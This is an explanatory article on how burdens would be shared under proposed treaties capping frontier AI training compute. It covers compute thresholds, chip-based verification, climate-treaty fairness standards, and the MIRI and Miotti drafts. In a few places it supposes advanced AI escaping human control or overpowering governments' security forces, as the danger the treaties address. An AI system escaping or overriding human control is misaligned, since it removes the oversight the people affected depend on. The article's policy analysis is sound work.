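# Fair distribution of burdens in international treaties limiting AI development

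## What an AI development treaty would limit, and what it would cost

An AI development treaty is an international agreement under which states would restrict how far companies, universities and armed forces may push the capabilities of artificial intelligence. Researchers and campaign groups have drafted several since 2023, and none is in force. The drafts target frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Some aim above all to prevent superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every intellectual task. (The Trump administration says "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, so the phrase in an American communiqué does not have this narrower meaning.)

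Treaty drafters fear that advanced models could help people mount cyber attacks or build weapons, and that humans could lose control of the systems. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals and the case for international action: national law alone does little against harms that cross borders, checking on chips takes cooperation because their supply chain is global, and states that compete without an agreement may neglect safety to keep up. But some of the states that would have to agree have leading AI laboratories and others have none, so the same rule would burden them differently, and they disagree about who should give up how much.

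### Why the limit falls on training compute

Most drafters would have a treaty limit training compute as a substitute for danger itself, which nobody can measure well. Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers test models for dangerous capabilities, but a small change in the wording of a prompt can shift the result, and the UK's AI Security Institute has said that such tests cannot certify a system as safe. Models with more training compute have tended to be more capable, a pattern researchers call "scaling laws", and a more capable model can do more harm. Compute is therefore useful as a first filter, though it proves nothing about a particular model. A major practical advantage is that compute depends on physical chips, which come from a few suppliers and which governments can find, count and withhold.

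A compute cap is a treaty limit on the training compute that one model may use. Laws have already set milder thresholds. The EU's AI Act classifies general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP as having "systemic risk", and President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Treaty proposals generally set lower thresholds. Scholefield and colleagues list 10²¹ FLOP from Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, 10²³ from Tolga Bilge, 10²⁴ from Robert Trager and colleagues, and 10²⁵ from the campaign group PauseAI.

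These figures are easier to understand as numbers of chips. Nvidia's H200 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, a plausible rate for a training run, one chip performs roughly 10²¹ operations in a month.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Where it appears | H200 chips needed to reach it in a month |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Miotti and Wasil | 1 |
| 10²³ | Bilge | 100 |
| 10²⁴ | Trager and colleagues | 1,000 |
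| 10²⁵ | PauseAI; EU AI Act | 10,000 |
| 10²⁶ | Biden's executive order | 100,000 |

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, by outside estimates. All four treaty proposals therefore set their thresholds below the training compute of a model that is more than three years old.

The drafts differ on what they would allow above the threshold. Scholefield and colleagues would let development continue under strict oversight, and a network of national AI safety institutes could order a pause if audits found an unacceptable risk. Bilge would let only a joint international laboratory train models above 10²³, and would ban training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ entirely.

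The parties (the states bound by the treaty) would also have to keep lowering the cap just to hold the risk steady. Programmers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer calculations, so a fixed cap would allow more capability every year. Miotti and Wasil want the parties to meet at least once a year to review the cap. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study compute thresholds in general, suggest reviews as often as every couple of months. This is awkward for a parliament, because the country's burden may have changed five years after parliament approves it.

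The computer scientist Sara Hooker objects that scaling laws describe past models and don't reliably predict the risk of future ones. Researchers also disagree about whether to count only the compute used for initial training or to include the compute used to refine the model and answer users. These complaints are fair, but the alternatives look worse. The quality of training data has no objective measure, a model's architecture is hard to quantify, and developers struggle to predict a model's capabilities before training it. Compute seems to remain the usual measure mostly because inspectors could check it.

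A treaty also needs verification, meaning methods that give one party confidence that another is keeping to the rules. A state that secretly trained past the cap while its rivals complied might gain a great deal, so each party has reason to suspect the others. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how verification could work for a compute cap. Inspectors would first locate the AI chips by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none leave. They would then exclude from further checks any sites that could not support a large training run. At the remaining sites, the operator would keep a register of what its chips had done. Inspectors would test the register, for instance by re-running some of the declared jobs, until too few unexplained chip-hours remained to hide a violation. Another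 option is to limit the speed of the data links between groups of chips, so that they can still process users' queries but cannot efficiently train a model together.

A lower cap makes all of this harder. Scher and Thiergart warn that a cheating state could spread one training run over many modest sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each. By the arithmetic above, a single site of that size would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about six days. They also judge that the vast majority of the techniques they survey need years of research before they can be used. Physical access can often substitute for the missing technology, they add, so a treaty signed soon would be intrusive.

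### What states would give up

A burden is anything a state gives up or pays under the treaty. It can be an absolute loss, which leaves the state worse off than it would have been without the treaty, or a relative loss, which leaves it worse off compared with its rivals. A state can suffer one without the other. Suppose one country has already trained models at the level of the cap and a second has not. The second can keep improving its models until they reach the cap, while the first can't advance any further. The first country then loses its lead, even if both grow richer in the meantime.

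Forgone growth and medicine are the hardest losses to see because they never come to exist, such as a factory that would have run better or a drug that a stronger model would have helped chemists find some years sooner. Since nobody can identify the patients who would have recovered, the loss is easy to ignore and just as easy to exaggerate. An accurate estimate would also have to subtract the harm that the treaty prevents. Politicians tend to describe the loss in terms of money. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, quotes Trump as open to "reasonable" regulation but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value."

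The leading states bear most of the burden of losing a military or commercial advantage. "We must stay ahead," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of the race with China in November 2026. He argued that attackers use Chinese models and that the best protection is for American laboratories to remain at the frontier. On that view, a cap would reduce American security as well as sales. A Chinese official could object similarly to a cap that froze the American lead.

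If a treaty capped training at 10²⁴ FLOP per model, a data centre with 100,000 H200 chips would reach the cap in about seven hours. Its owner could still rent out the chips to run existing models or train smaller ones, but an owner who had borrowed money expecting ever larger training runs would be left with a stranded asset, a data centre that could not earn back what it cost.

A low cap would also restrict people who have never worked near the frontier. At 10²¹ FLOP, a doctoral student with one good chip would hit the limit in about a month. Inspection is a burden even for a state that intends to comply, because it brings foreigners into buildings that may hold commercial or military secrets. An inspector who re-runs a training job may also learn how the job works. Scher and Thiergart propose doing the re-runs in a data centre that all sides trust not to leak, though they call this "a tall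 order."

If a treaty lets only a joint laboratory, or only the present leaders, hold the strongest models, states without frontier laboratories will depend on the holders' terms of access. For example, on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and both China's foreign ministry and its commerce ministry objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The rules reach overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The rules are not part of a treaty, and China is a rival of the United States rather than a trusted customer, but a country that ran its hospitals on a foreign model would be open to the same kind of decision.

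### Signing, ratifying and complying

A government that signs a treaty accepts the text and declares an intention to join. The state is normally bound only when it ratifies the treaty, a formal act that follows domestic approval. It complies if it then meets its obligations. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol on climate change but never ratified it, while Canada ratified it, exceeded its emissions target and withdrew.

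In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game. A negotiator bargains with other states and also with the people at home whose assent she needs, who may include legislators, ministries, generals and industries. Putnam called the range of deals that the home side would accept its "win-set", and an agreement can last only if it lies inside the win-sets of both countries.

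In a hypothetical case, the Americans who must approve a treaty would accept any cap between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP, and their Chinese counterparts any cap between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶. Negotiators could then settle on any cap from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. If American senators then refused anything below 3 × 10²⁶, no cap would be acceptable to both sides. A side payment, which is a benefit to a state or a domestic group in return for accepting the treaty, might make the ranges overlap again. One possible side payment is access to the other side's models.

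Putnam also argued that a narrow win-set can help a negotiator win concessions, because she can truthfully say that her legislature will reject anything less. But it also raises the chance that the talks fail, or that a leader signs in good faith and then cannot deliver what was promised. Leaders without an elected legislature face domestic constraints too, since even in one-party states they need the support of armies, ministries and factions.

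The United States has domestic pressure both for and against limiting AI development. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, while Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Republicans suffered setbacks in the November 2026 midterm elections, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists Washington's shifting politics among the threats to the détente with China. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times he thought the elections had not changed Trump's basic approach.

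When people ask whether a treaty deserves their support, they may be asking about either of two kinds of legitimacy. Normative legitimacy is a treaty's right to be obeyed, while sociological legitimacy is people's belief that it has that right, which polls can measure. A treaty could have one without the other. It could divide its burdens fairly and still seem unfair to most voters, or be popular with every government that helped write it and still wrong a hundred states that had no say. On most accounts, an unfair division of burdens counts against a treaty's normative legitimacy, but it damages sociological legitimacy only if people notice the unfairness and mind it.

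### Where diplomacy stands

Governments have so far agreed to talk about AI, but no binding international limit on frontier development exists. The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Expectations for that month's summit in Washington were low. Trump wrote beforehand that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), though the two governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Their official texts differ on the timing of the next exchange, which the White House promised "by November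 2026" and the Chinese State Council "in November 2026" (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). It does not oblige any other state to do anything.

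On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to share their best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither sharing these practices nor setting up an incident channel would require either country to give up growth, chips or its place in the race, which may be why they could agree on both so quickly.

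Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination against the safety risks of AI and said that it must always remain under human control. Bessent announced the next day that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. This is the closest the talks have come to a shared limit, but it concerns the use of AI in war, not its development. VOA notes that no written statement from the meeting includes it, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

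The next round of the US-China AI dialogue was set for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary published on 24 November, proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs are expected to be the unresolved issue, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

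## How a fair share can be measured

Governments have argued since the late 1980s about how to divide the cost of protecting the climate, and most of the usual standards for sharing burdens come from that argument. These standards are the obvious place to start for AI, though some fit it badly.

*Burden Differentiation* (Ringius, Torvanger and Underdal, 2000) distinguishes principles, formulas and indicators. A principle is a general norm, for instance that whoever caused a problem should fix it. A formula turns the principle into an obligation for each state, and an indicator is the data the formula uses, such as emissions per head. Governments that agree on a principle may still disagree about the formula, because a different starting year can shift a large part of the cost from one country to another. Negotiators also tend to favour whichever standard suits their own side.

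### Standards from the climate talks

Talks usually start from equal obligations, and any country that wants different treatment has to argue for it. For AI, equal obligations would mean the same compute cap and inspection regime for the United States, Uruguay and every other country. But a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would stop work at the leading American laboratories, while it would have no effect in a country where nobody planned to train a model that large. Ringius and colleagues think equal obligations have a firm basis only if the parties are alike in all relevant respects, which they never are in global negotiations.

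Negotiators often respond to differences in size by asking for equal percentages. The first international rules on acid rain required every party to cut its emissions by the same percentage from a baseline. An AI treaty could make every state cut its computing power by 40%, or make every state give up the same percentage of its national income. Inspectors could check a cut in computing power by counting chips, whereas the income version needs a credible estimate of what the treaty costs each economy. The baseline date matters too, because states that build more chips before it can keep more after the cut. If China doubled its stock during the talks, before the baseline date, it would keep twice as many chips.

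The philosopher Henry Shue, in *Global environment and international inequality* (1999), shows how a flat percentage can be unfair. In his example, three parties have 90, 30 and 9 units, each worth $100 a year, and everyone must contribute a third. They keep $6,000, $2,000 and $600. Where the poorest party lives, nobody can survive on less than $750, so it alone can't live on what remains, even though it contributes only a tenth as much as the richest. Computing power has no minimum as clear as this. Still, a country with one small data centre, used to forecast the weather and read hospital scans, might suffer more from a 40% cut than a country with dozens of large ones.

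An equal percentage cut also protects existing positions, because it leaves every state in the same rank. Some negotiators treat protecting those positions as a standard of fairness in itself. Fisheries managers use historic catches to set quotas, OPEC considers past oil production, and the naval powers divided battleship tonnage by ratio in 1922. Ringius and colleagues add that past behaviour can support a claim to keep a position only if that behaviour was legitimate. They expect a claim to keep polluting based on past emissions to fail, since the polluter is also to blame for the problem. Anyone who thinks the race for the lead in AI created the danger would raise the same objection to an American claim to keep that lead.

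Negotiators would also have to decide whether China's baseline should include smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025 (with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million), roughly a third of the country's total. American negotiators would presumably argue that smuggling should not entitle a country to a quota, and Chinese negotiators that American export controls were never legitimate.

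Another standard gives every person an equal share. In climate policy, this means each state may emit in proportion to its population, on the grounds that nobody owns the atmosphere. The argument applies better to the safe limit on AI development than to chips, because somebody designed, built and paid for each chip. If the world can tolerate only so much AI development, the room under that limit is scarce and nobody made it, and it is hard to see why an American should have a larger claim to it than a Nigerian. A variant allocates shares by need. Climate negotiators have distinguished emissions that secure a decent standard of living from emissions for luxuries, and a treaty could similarly restrict only frontier development and leave medical or agricultural uses of AI alone.

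Ability to pay is a simpler measure. Shue holds that when everyone must contribute to a common project, those with the most resources should normally contribute the most, and at a higher rate. This suits the parts of an AI treaty that cost money, such as inspectors' salaries, the chip register and research on verification. It's less useful for deciding who should give up a lead, because being rich doesn't make a state's lead easy to give up.

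Under the responsibility standard, whoever created the danger pays for reducing it. Shue's version is stricter than the familiar "polluter pays" rule, which only makes polluters cover the costs of pollution from now on. He argues that a party that got ahead by imposing costs on others without their consent must take on extra burdens at least equal to the unfair advantage it took. He answers the three usual objections, and his answers work differently for AI:

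- Poor countries benefited from industrialisation too. Shue replies that they mostly had to pay for what they received. That reply is weaker for AI, since many people in poor countries use AI models free of charge.
- The polluters couldn't have known. Shue thinks this confuses punishment with responsibility, because we often hold people responsible for damage they could not foresee. Diplomats are more lenient, according to Ringius and colleagues, and accept ignorance as an excuse if the science of the time gave no warning. AI developers could hardly plead ignorance. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance that advanced AI ends humanity within thirty years at 10 to 20%, and the heads of leading laboratories have issued warnings of their own.
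- People today shouldn't pay for what their grandparents did. Shue replies that they still live off the results. For AI the question barely arises, since frontier development is so recent.

However, most of the harm from AI has not happened yet. Industry has already warmed the planet by a measurable amount, while a laboratory that trained a powerful model without incident has imposed only a risk. States would have to agree that imposing a risk counts as causing harm before they could charge anyone for it.

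Shue also defends a guaranteed minimum, under which people who lack the essentials of a decent life should not have to pay even for their own cooperation. Ringius and colleagues describe a similar principle in diplomatic practice. States that are much alike take on equal obligations, states that differ more take on proportional ones, and the poorest are exempt from any duty for which they are not fully compensated. Negotiators usually sort countries into a few groups and bargain hardest over where to draw the lines. An AI treaty could easily spare the poorest states the cost of inspections. Exempting them from the cap itself would be riskier, since a foreign company could then move its largest training runs there.

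For the climate, all three of Shue's principles lead to the conclusion that the wealthy industrial states should bear the initial costs. Their conclusions overlap much less for AI. Responsibility and ability to pay both put a heavy burden on the United States, which is rich and leads the field. But China shares the responsibility and has a far lower income per head, while the EU and Japan are rich and have trained few frontier models. Metz (2000), in *International equity in climate change policy*, found no objective ground for preferring any one principle and considered mixed approaches the most promising. A mixed approach seems even harder to avoid for AI.

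### Dividing 100 units of computing power

A simple example shows how much the choice of standard matters. Suppose the world has 100 units of AI computing power, of which the United States holds 75, China 15, the EU 5 and all other states 5. The figures for the United States, China and the EU come from *AI race needs a brake pedal*, an opinion article in The Korea Times by Nicolas Miailhe, who co-founded the diplomacy platform AI Safety Connect. The three rules below are invented, and the last row uses approximate current populations.

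| Rule | US | China | EU | All others | Total | US to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 75 | 15 | 5 | 5 | 100 | 5:1 |
| Ceiling of 10 per bloc | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 30 | 1:1 |
| 40% cut for all | 45 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 60 | 5:1 |
| 60 units divided by population | 2.5 | 10 | 3 | 44 | 60 | about 1:4 |

Each rule treats everyone equally in some sense, but depending on the rule, the United States keeps five times as much as China, the same amount, or a quarter as much. The ceiling of 10 is also stricter overall, since it leaves only 30 units in the world. A ceiling of 35 would leave 60 units, as the other two rules do, and the United States would make the entire cut.

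The starting shares are already out of date. The American and Chinese figures match a dataset of large computing clusters from Epoch AI, which gave the United States about three-quarters and China 15% as of May 2025. Epoch has since retired that dataset, which covered an estimated 10–20% of the world's cluster performance. In October 2026 it published new estimates based on customs records and China's own chip production. These indicate that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of about 7:1. *Tomorrow's market today* (2026), from the European Council on Foreign Relations, reports that the think tank Bruegel's 2026 estimate for the EU is still about 5%, although Bruegel puts the American share higher, at around 78%. Combining Epoch's two figures with Bruegel's 5% leaves roughly 13% for everyone else.

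These revisions change which states bear a burden. China would lose 5 units under the ceiling of 10 if it held 15, but with 10 units it would lose nothing under either the ceiling or the per-person rule. Other states together now hold 13 units, so they would lose 3 under the ceiling if the treaty counted them as one bloc, and probably nothing if it counted them separately.

A treaty would also need to define whose computing power it was counting. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, but a company may own chips in another country and rent them to customers in a third. China's share is especially uncertain. Researchers at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100 chips, including chips abroad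 that Chinese users can access remotely, but claims to be accurate only to within an order of magnitude. A formula based on national shares would give every government a reason to dispute the count.

### Absolute and relative loss

China ends up with 9 or 10 units under all three rules in the table, a loss of about 5 or 6 units. Its relative position varies much more, from a fifth of the American total to four times as much. The choice of rule would therefore matter a great deal to a Chinese government that cared about the rivalry, but very little to one that cared only about its own computing power.

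The 40% cut takes 30 units from the United States. It preserves the American lead over China as a ratio, which stays at 5:1, but the absolute gap shrinks from 60 units to 36. The smaller gap could matter if military advantage depended on how many more systems the United States could run than China.

Absolute losses are easier to compensate than relative ones. If a treaty prevented a catastrophe, every party could end up better off than without the treaty, and any party that still lost could receive money. But any position the United States loses relative to China is a gain for China, so a payment that restored one country's position would worsen the other's.

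It's debatable whether a relative loss is unfair. Shue's guaranteed minimum protects people who have less than enough, and a state with 10 units can't complain on that ground just because its rival also has 10. A defence ministry would answer that the rival may use its new strength, which would turn the relative loss into an absolute one. This fear is reasonable between adversaries, but it gives Beijing as much reason to resist a rule that keeps the ratio at 5:1 as it gives Washington to insist on one.

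### Why a cap on training runs is different

The illustration limits national totals, whereas the existing drafts cap single training runs. Under a cap on single runs, a state can own any number of chips, and the burden falls on whoever would have trained a model above the cap.

With the equivalent of 2.8 million H100 chips, each running at the speed the earlier conversion assumed for the H200, China could train about 280 models of 10²⁵ FLOP every month. The United States, with seven times as many chips, could train about 2,000. Both countries would be complying with a 10²⁵ FLOP cap without having given up any chips, but neither could combine its chips to train one much larger model.

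The developers of such models are mostly in the United States and China. These two countries account for nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models in a chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on Epoch AI's database of notable models. Even there, the direct burden would fall on a few companies, since Epoch finds that most AI computing power probably doesn't go to the frontier laboratories. Other chip owners could carry on much as before, unless they had been counting on the laboratories as customers.

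Some of the fairness standards make little sense when applied to the size of a single training run. If the cap depended on population, Malta could train only tiny models, although half a million people need as capable a medical model as a billion do. An equal percentage cut in each country's largest run would preserve the laboratories' current ranking. Equal shares per person would work better for allocating access to models or dividing a limited number of permits to train above the cap.

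### Valuing benefits that never arrive

Governments would find it hard to compare their sacrifices even with perfect data on chips, because each sacrifice depends on how dangerous the government making it thinks AI is. Two governments might both expect unrestricted AI to add 5% to national income, and both believe that a treaty would remove a risk of losing all of it. A government that puts this risk at 10% expects a net gain of 5% from signing, while one that puts it at 1% expects a net loss of 4% and will want compensation. (These figures are invented, but 10% is not an extreme view, since Hinton's estimate is 10 to 20%.) Nobody can check what a government privately believes, so a worried government could understate its fears to get compensation.

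One way to share costs is to charge each state according to how much it benefits from the treaty. Ringius and colleagues expected climate negotiators to reject this because it would have charged the most to poor countries vulnerable to other countries' pollution, and because nobody knew well enough how much each country would suffer. The benefits of an AI treaty are at least as uncertain. If the main danger is that humans lose control of AI, everyone benefits from preventing it, and costs might reasonably be shared in proportion to population. If the main danger is cyber attacks on banks and power grids, rich countries that rely heavily on computers benefit most and should perhaps pay most. States that disagree about the main danger will therefore disagree about the shares, even if they all accept the principle.

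Regular reassessment would help a little, since the parties could adjust the shares as they learned more. In the climate talks, the United States pressed developing countries to promise contributions later, once they were richer and emitted more. An AI treaty could give China easier terms that expire once its income per head reaches a certain level. But regular reassessment would make the choice of assessor more important.

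### Who negotiates, votes and judges

Procedural fairness concerns how parties reach and apply a decision, rather than what each ends up with. The American climate policy group C2ES (1998) counts both fair process and fair outcomes as parts of equity, and Metz also considers decision making an equity issue in its own right. Because there is no generally accepted standard for fair outcomes, a government might more easily defend a share it dislikes if it helped choose the procedure.

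So far the main talks are between the United States and China, although a treaty would probably have to bind many other states. Miailhe writes in The Korea Times that many "middle powers" want a say in the standards but lack the computing power to build rival models. He suggests that they pool their resources in a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, which would give them bargaining power and a stronger claim to take part in verification. This may be good tactical advice, but it looks doubtful as a principle of fairness, because it makes a country's influence depend on its hardware, even though a state with no advanced chips would be equally exposed if someone else's system escaped control.

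Voting rules could matter more than the treaty's original text, since the parties would have to keep lowering the cap as training methods improved. If votes were proportional to computing power, the United States could decide everything alone. If they were proportional to population, it would have about 4% of the votes and China about 17%. With one vote per state, countries without a frontier laboratory could tighten the cap while giving up almost nothing themselves. A unanimity rule would let any party block a reduction. A possible compromise is to require separate majorities among the states with frontier laboratories and those without, so that neither group could impose a burden on the other.

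Someone must also judge violations. The United States would not accept a Chinese verdict on its data centres, or China an American one, and much of the evidence might come from intelligence agencies that would refuse to show it to a neutral panel. Miailhe wants independent experts to do the evaluations and an international body to eventually enforce the rules. The choice of inspectors also affects how burdens are shared. If they visited Chinese sites every month and American sites once a year, China would bear a heavier burden even though both countries had the same cap.

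## The view that one rule should bind every state

Some campaigners want to bind every state to the same prohibition, which would avoid most of the bargaining over each state's share of the burden. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, published a full draft of such a treaty in November 2025. Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, makes a similar case to a wider public. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026), he urged governments to act now instead of waiting for another "warning shot".

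### The common-danger argument

The case for a common prohibition has four steps:

1. Superintelligence might kill everyone, including the citizens of the country that built it.
2. Any state with enough chips might build it, so no state can protect its citizens by holding back alone.
3. A prohibition that covers every state would therefore protect every person.
4. The states and companies nearest to superintelligence create most of the danger, and they would have to give up the most.

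If all four hold, the prohibition satisfies two of the standards from the climate talks at once: equal obligations and responsibility.

MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of the draft calls catastrophe "the most likely outcome" if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, but the argument for a halt does not require odds that high. The full draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), argues that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, because the nuclear industry and others already take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. It cites a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. The survey shows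 that the fear is common among specialists, but it is weaker evidence that the fear is accurate, since nobody has a track record of forecasting superintelligence.

A person can also accept the danger and reject the ban. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in November 2026 that people could lose control of AI that improves itself. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, he still believes a good outcome is possible if the whole industry changes course. MIRI's researchers disagree because they think nobody, including regulators, knows how to make such a system safe.

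On the claim that no state can protect itself alone, Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They estimate that a joint American and Chinese pause, without enforcement elsewhere, would gain perhaps a couple of years. These are rough guesses from 2025, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the exact figures.

Miotti added in Persuasion in June 2026 that no country has an interest in anyone, including itself, building superintelligence, because such a system could overpower any government's security forces. If he is right, a state loses nothing of value by giving up superintelligence itself, but it does lose the useful AI that companies would have built on the way there.

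### What MIRI's draft requires, and of whom

The draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4. Companies could keep running their existing models but could not use more than 10²³ FLOP to retrain one. The leading American and Chinese laboratories would bear nearly all of this burden. They could not train successors to their best models or improve the existing ones by much.

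Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site, either of whom could refuse. This rule would affect many more people, since 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips can reach 10²² FLOP in about a week. A developer in France or South Korea would have to submit its training code and let inspectors see its data. The treaty's technical body would then share information about the run with the American and Chinese governments, the home governments of the developer's strongest competitors. The technical body could make exceptions for medicine, self-driving cars and other uses it considered safe, but the United States or China could veto those too.

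Every party would have to register all clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents and place them in monitored facilities within 120 days. A cluster at the limit cost around $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares it to what a well-funded university laboratory has. Large data centres could stay where they are, under the same owners, with inspectors on site, but a university might have to ship its chips elsewhere and use them remotely. Small owners would therefore do most of the moving. This would be more inconvenient than disastrous, since many researchers already rent computing power remotely.

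Inspectors would also monitor chip factories, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. This would significantly affect only a few countries. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print them, and South Korean and American companies dominate the market for the memory that AI chips use. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without formally joining the treaty, as it does for its nuclear facilities. It would then carry one of the treaty's heaviest burdens without having a vote.

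The most unusual part of the draft is its research restrictions, which would require parties to stop work on better general-purpose training methods and on faster or more efficient AI chips. Better methods have cut the computation needed for a given capability to about a third each year. After four years at that rate, training that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take roughly 10²², which is close to the size of run that needs no approval. A compute cap without research restrictions would therefore fail unless inspectors eventually monitored home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider worse than restricting research.

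The restrictions would end individual scientists' careers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the main conferences. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, monitor where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Each party would have to punish anyone who did prohibited research. MIRI proposes offering former AI developers funded jobs in safer fields, as Western governments did for Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s. Applied work on drug discovery, climate models or industrial robots could continue. Nvidia would lose the yearly chip improvements that are its main reason to expect repeat customers.

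An Executive Council would run the treaty, and its only initial members would be the United States and China. They would fund the regular budget, so poorer states would not have to pay for the central body, though each party would still need its own enforcement agency. A state accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation didn't satisfy the accuser, the council could order a short-notice inspection, make the state surrender chips, or call for sanctions. The council could also amend the treaty without the consent of the other parties, who could only make recommendations.

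A party could withdraw after a year's notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. This requirement is the same for every party, but the United States would have to give up far more than Uruguay.

### How the 2023 draft differed

Before MIRI, Miotti (2023) proposed a common prohibition in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which set out a shorter draft generally credited to Miotti and Akash Wasil. The 10²¹ FLOP threshold associated with that draft is where regulation would begin, while the ban would begin at 10²⁴ FLOP, as in MIRI's draft.

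| | Miotti (2023) | Scher and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Training ban | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Above 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Oversight | Above 10²¹ FLOP | Above 10²² FLOP |
| Existing models over the limit | Ban on possession and use | Owners may keep running them |
| Review of the thresholds | Conference of all parties, every year | Technical body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes |
| Disputes | Negotiation or other peaceful means | Decision by the council |
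| Withdrawal | Six months' notice | Twelve months' notice; loss of large chip clusters |
| Non-parties | No specific measures | No AI chips; possible sabotage or attack |

The earlier draft treats states more equally. Every party would attend the annual conference, nobody could keep a model that others may not build, and the parties would commit to sharing the benefits of safe AI globally. But states would report their own chips and work out the inspection rules later, and the draft does very little to deter a state that cheats or stays outside. MIRI's researchers included far more enforcement in their draft, but they did so by giving two governments most of the power.

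### An equal rule for unequal states

Like an equal percentage cut, MIRI's uniform ban would protect existing positions, most clearly in its treatment of existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Throughout the treaty, their owners could keep selling access to them, but a Brazilian company that started a year too late could not train an equivalent. Joining would not give Brazil a right to use these models either, because a party could access a model it did not train only with the owner's consent. Brazil could still download the many models that developers have released openly, which weakens the complaint but does not help with the models that companies keep private.

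China has a similar grievance about chips. It is trying to build its own supply chain but lags behind. Under the draft, research into better chip fabrication would stop, and nobody could sell chipmaking equipment to another country unless both council members agreed. The United States could therefore block China from buying the machines it lacks, and the research ban would prevent China from developing better ones. China could block American purchases in return, but the United States and its allies already have most of what they need.

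The United States would complain too. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their proposal. Both complaints are accurate because they concern different things. American laboratories would lose the chance to pull further ahead, but they would keep their existing models, and the country would keep its larger stock of chips. How much this matters depends on how long the halt lasts. MIRI's researchers expect it to last until developers can build superintelligence safely, potentially decades, so a country that started late could have to buy AI services from others for a generation.

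The council may be harder to defend than the cap. Its members decide by consensus, so the United States could veto a short-notice inspection of an American data centre, and China could do the same for a Chinese one. Either country would presumably also have to consent to a finding that it had broken the treaty. No other party has this protection. Scher and colleagues reply that no treaty can work without both countries, that neither would accept being outvoted, and that a smaller council can amend the rules faster as the technology changes. They also leave room for more members later. These reasons explain why two great powers would want such a council, but it is odd to let two governments decide what counts as a violation when the danger is common to eight billion people.

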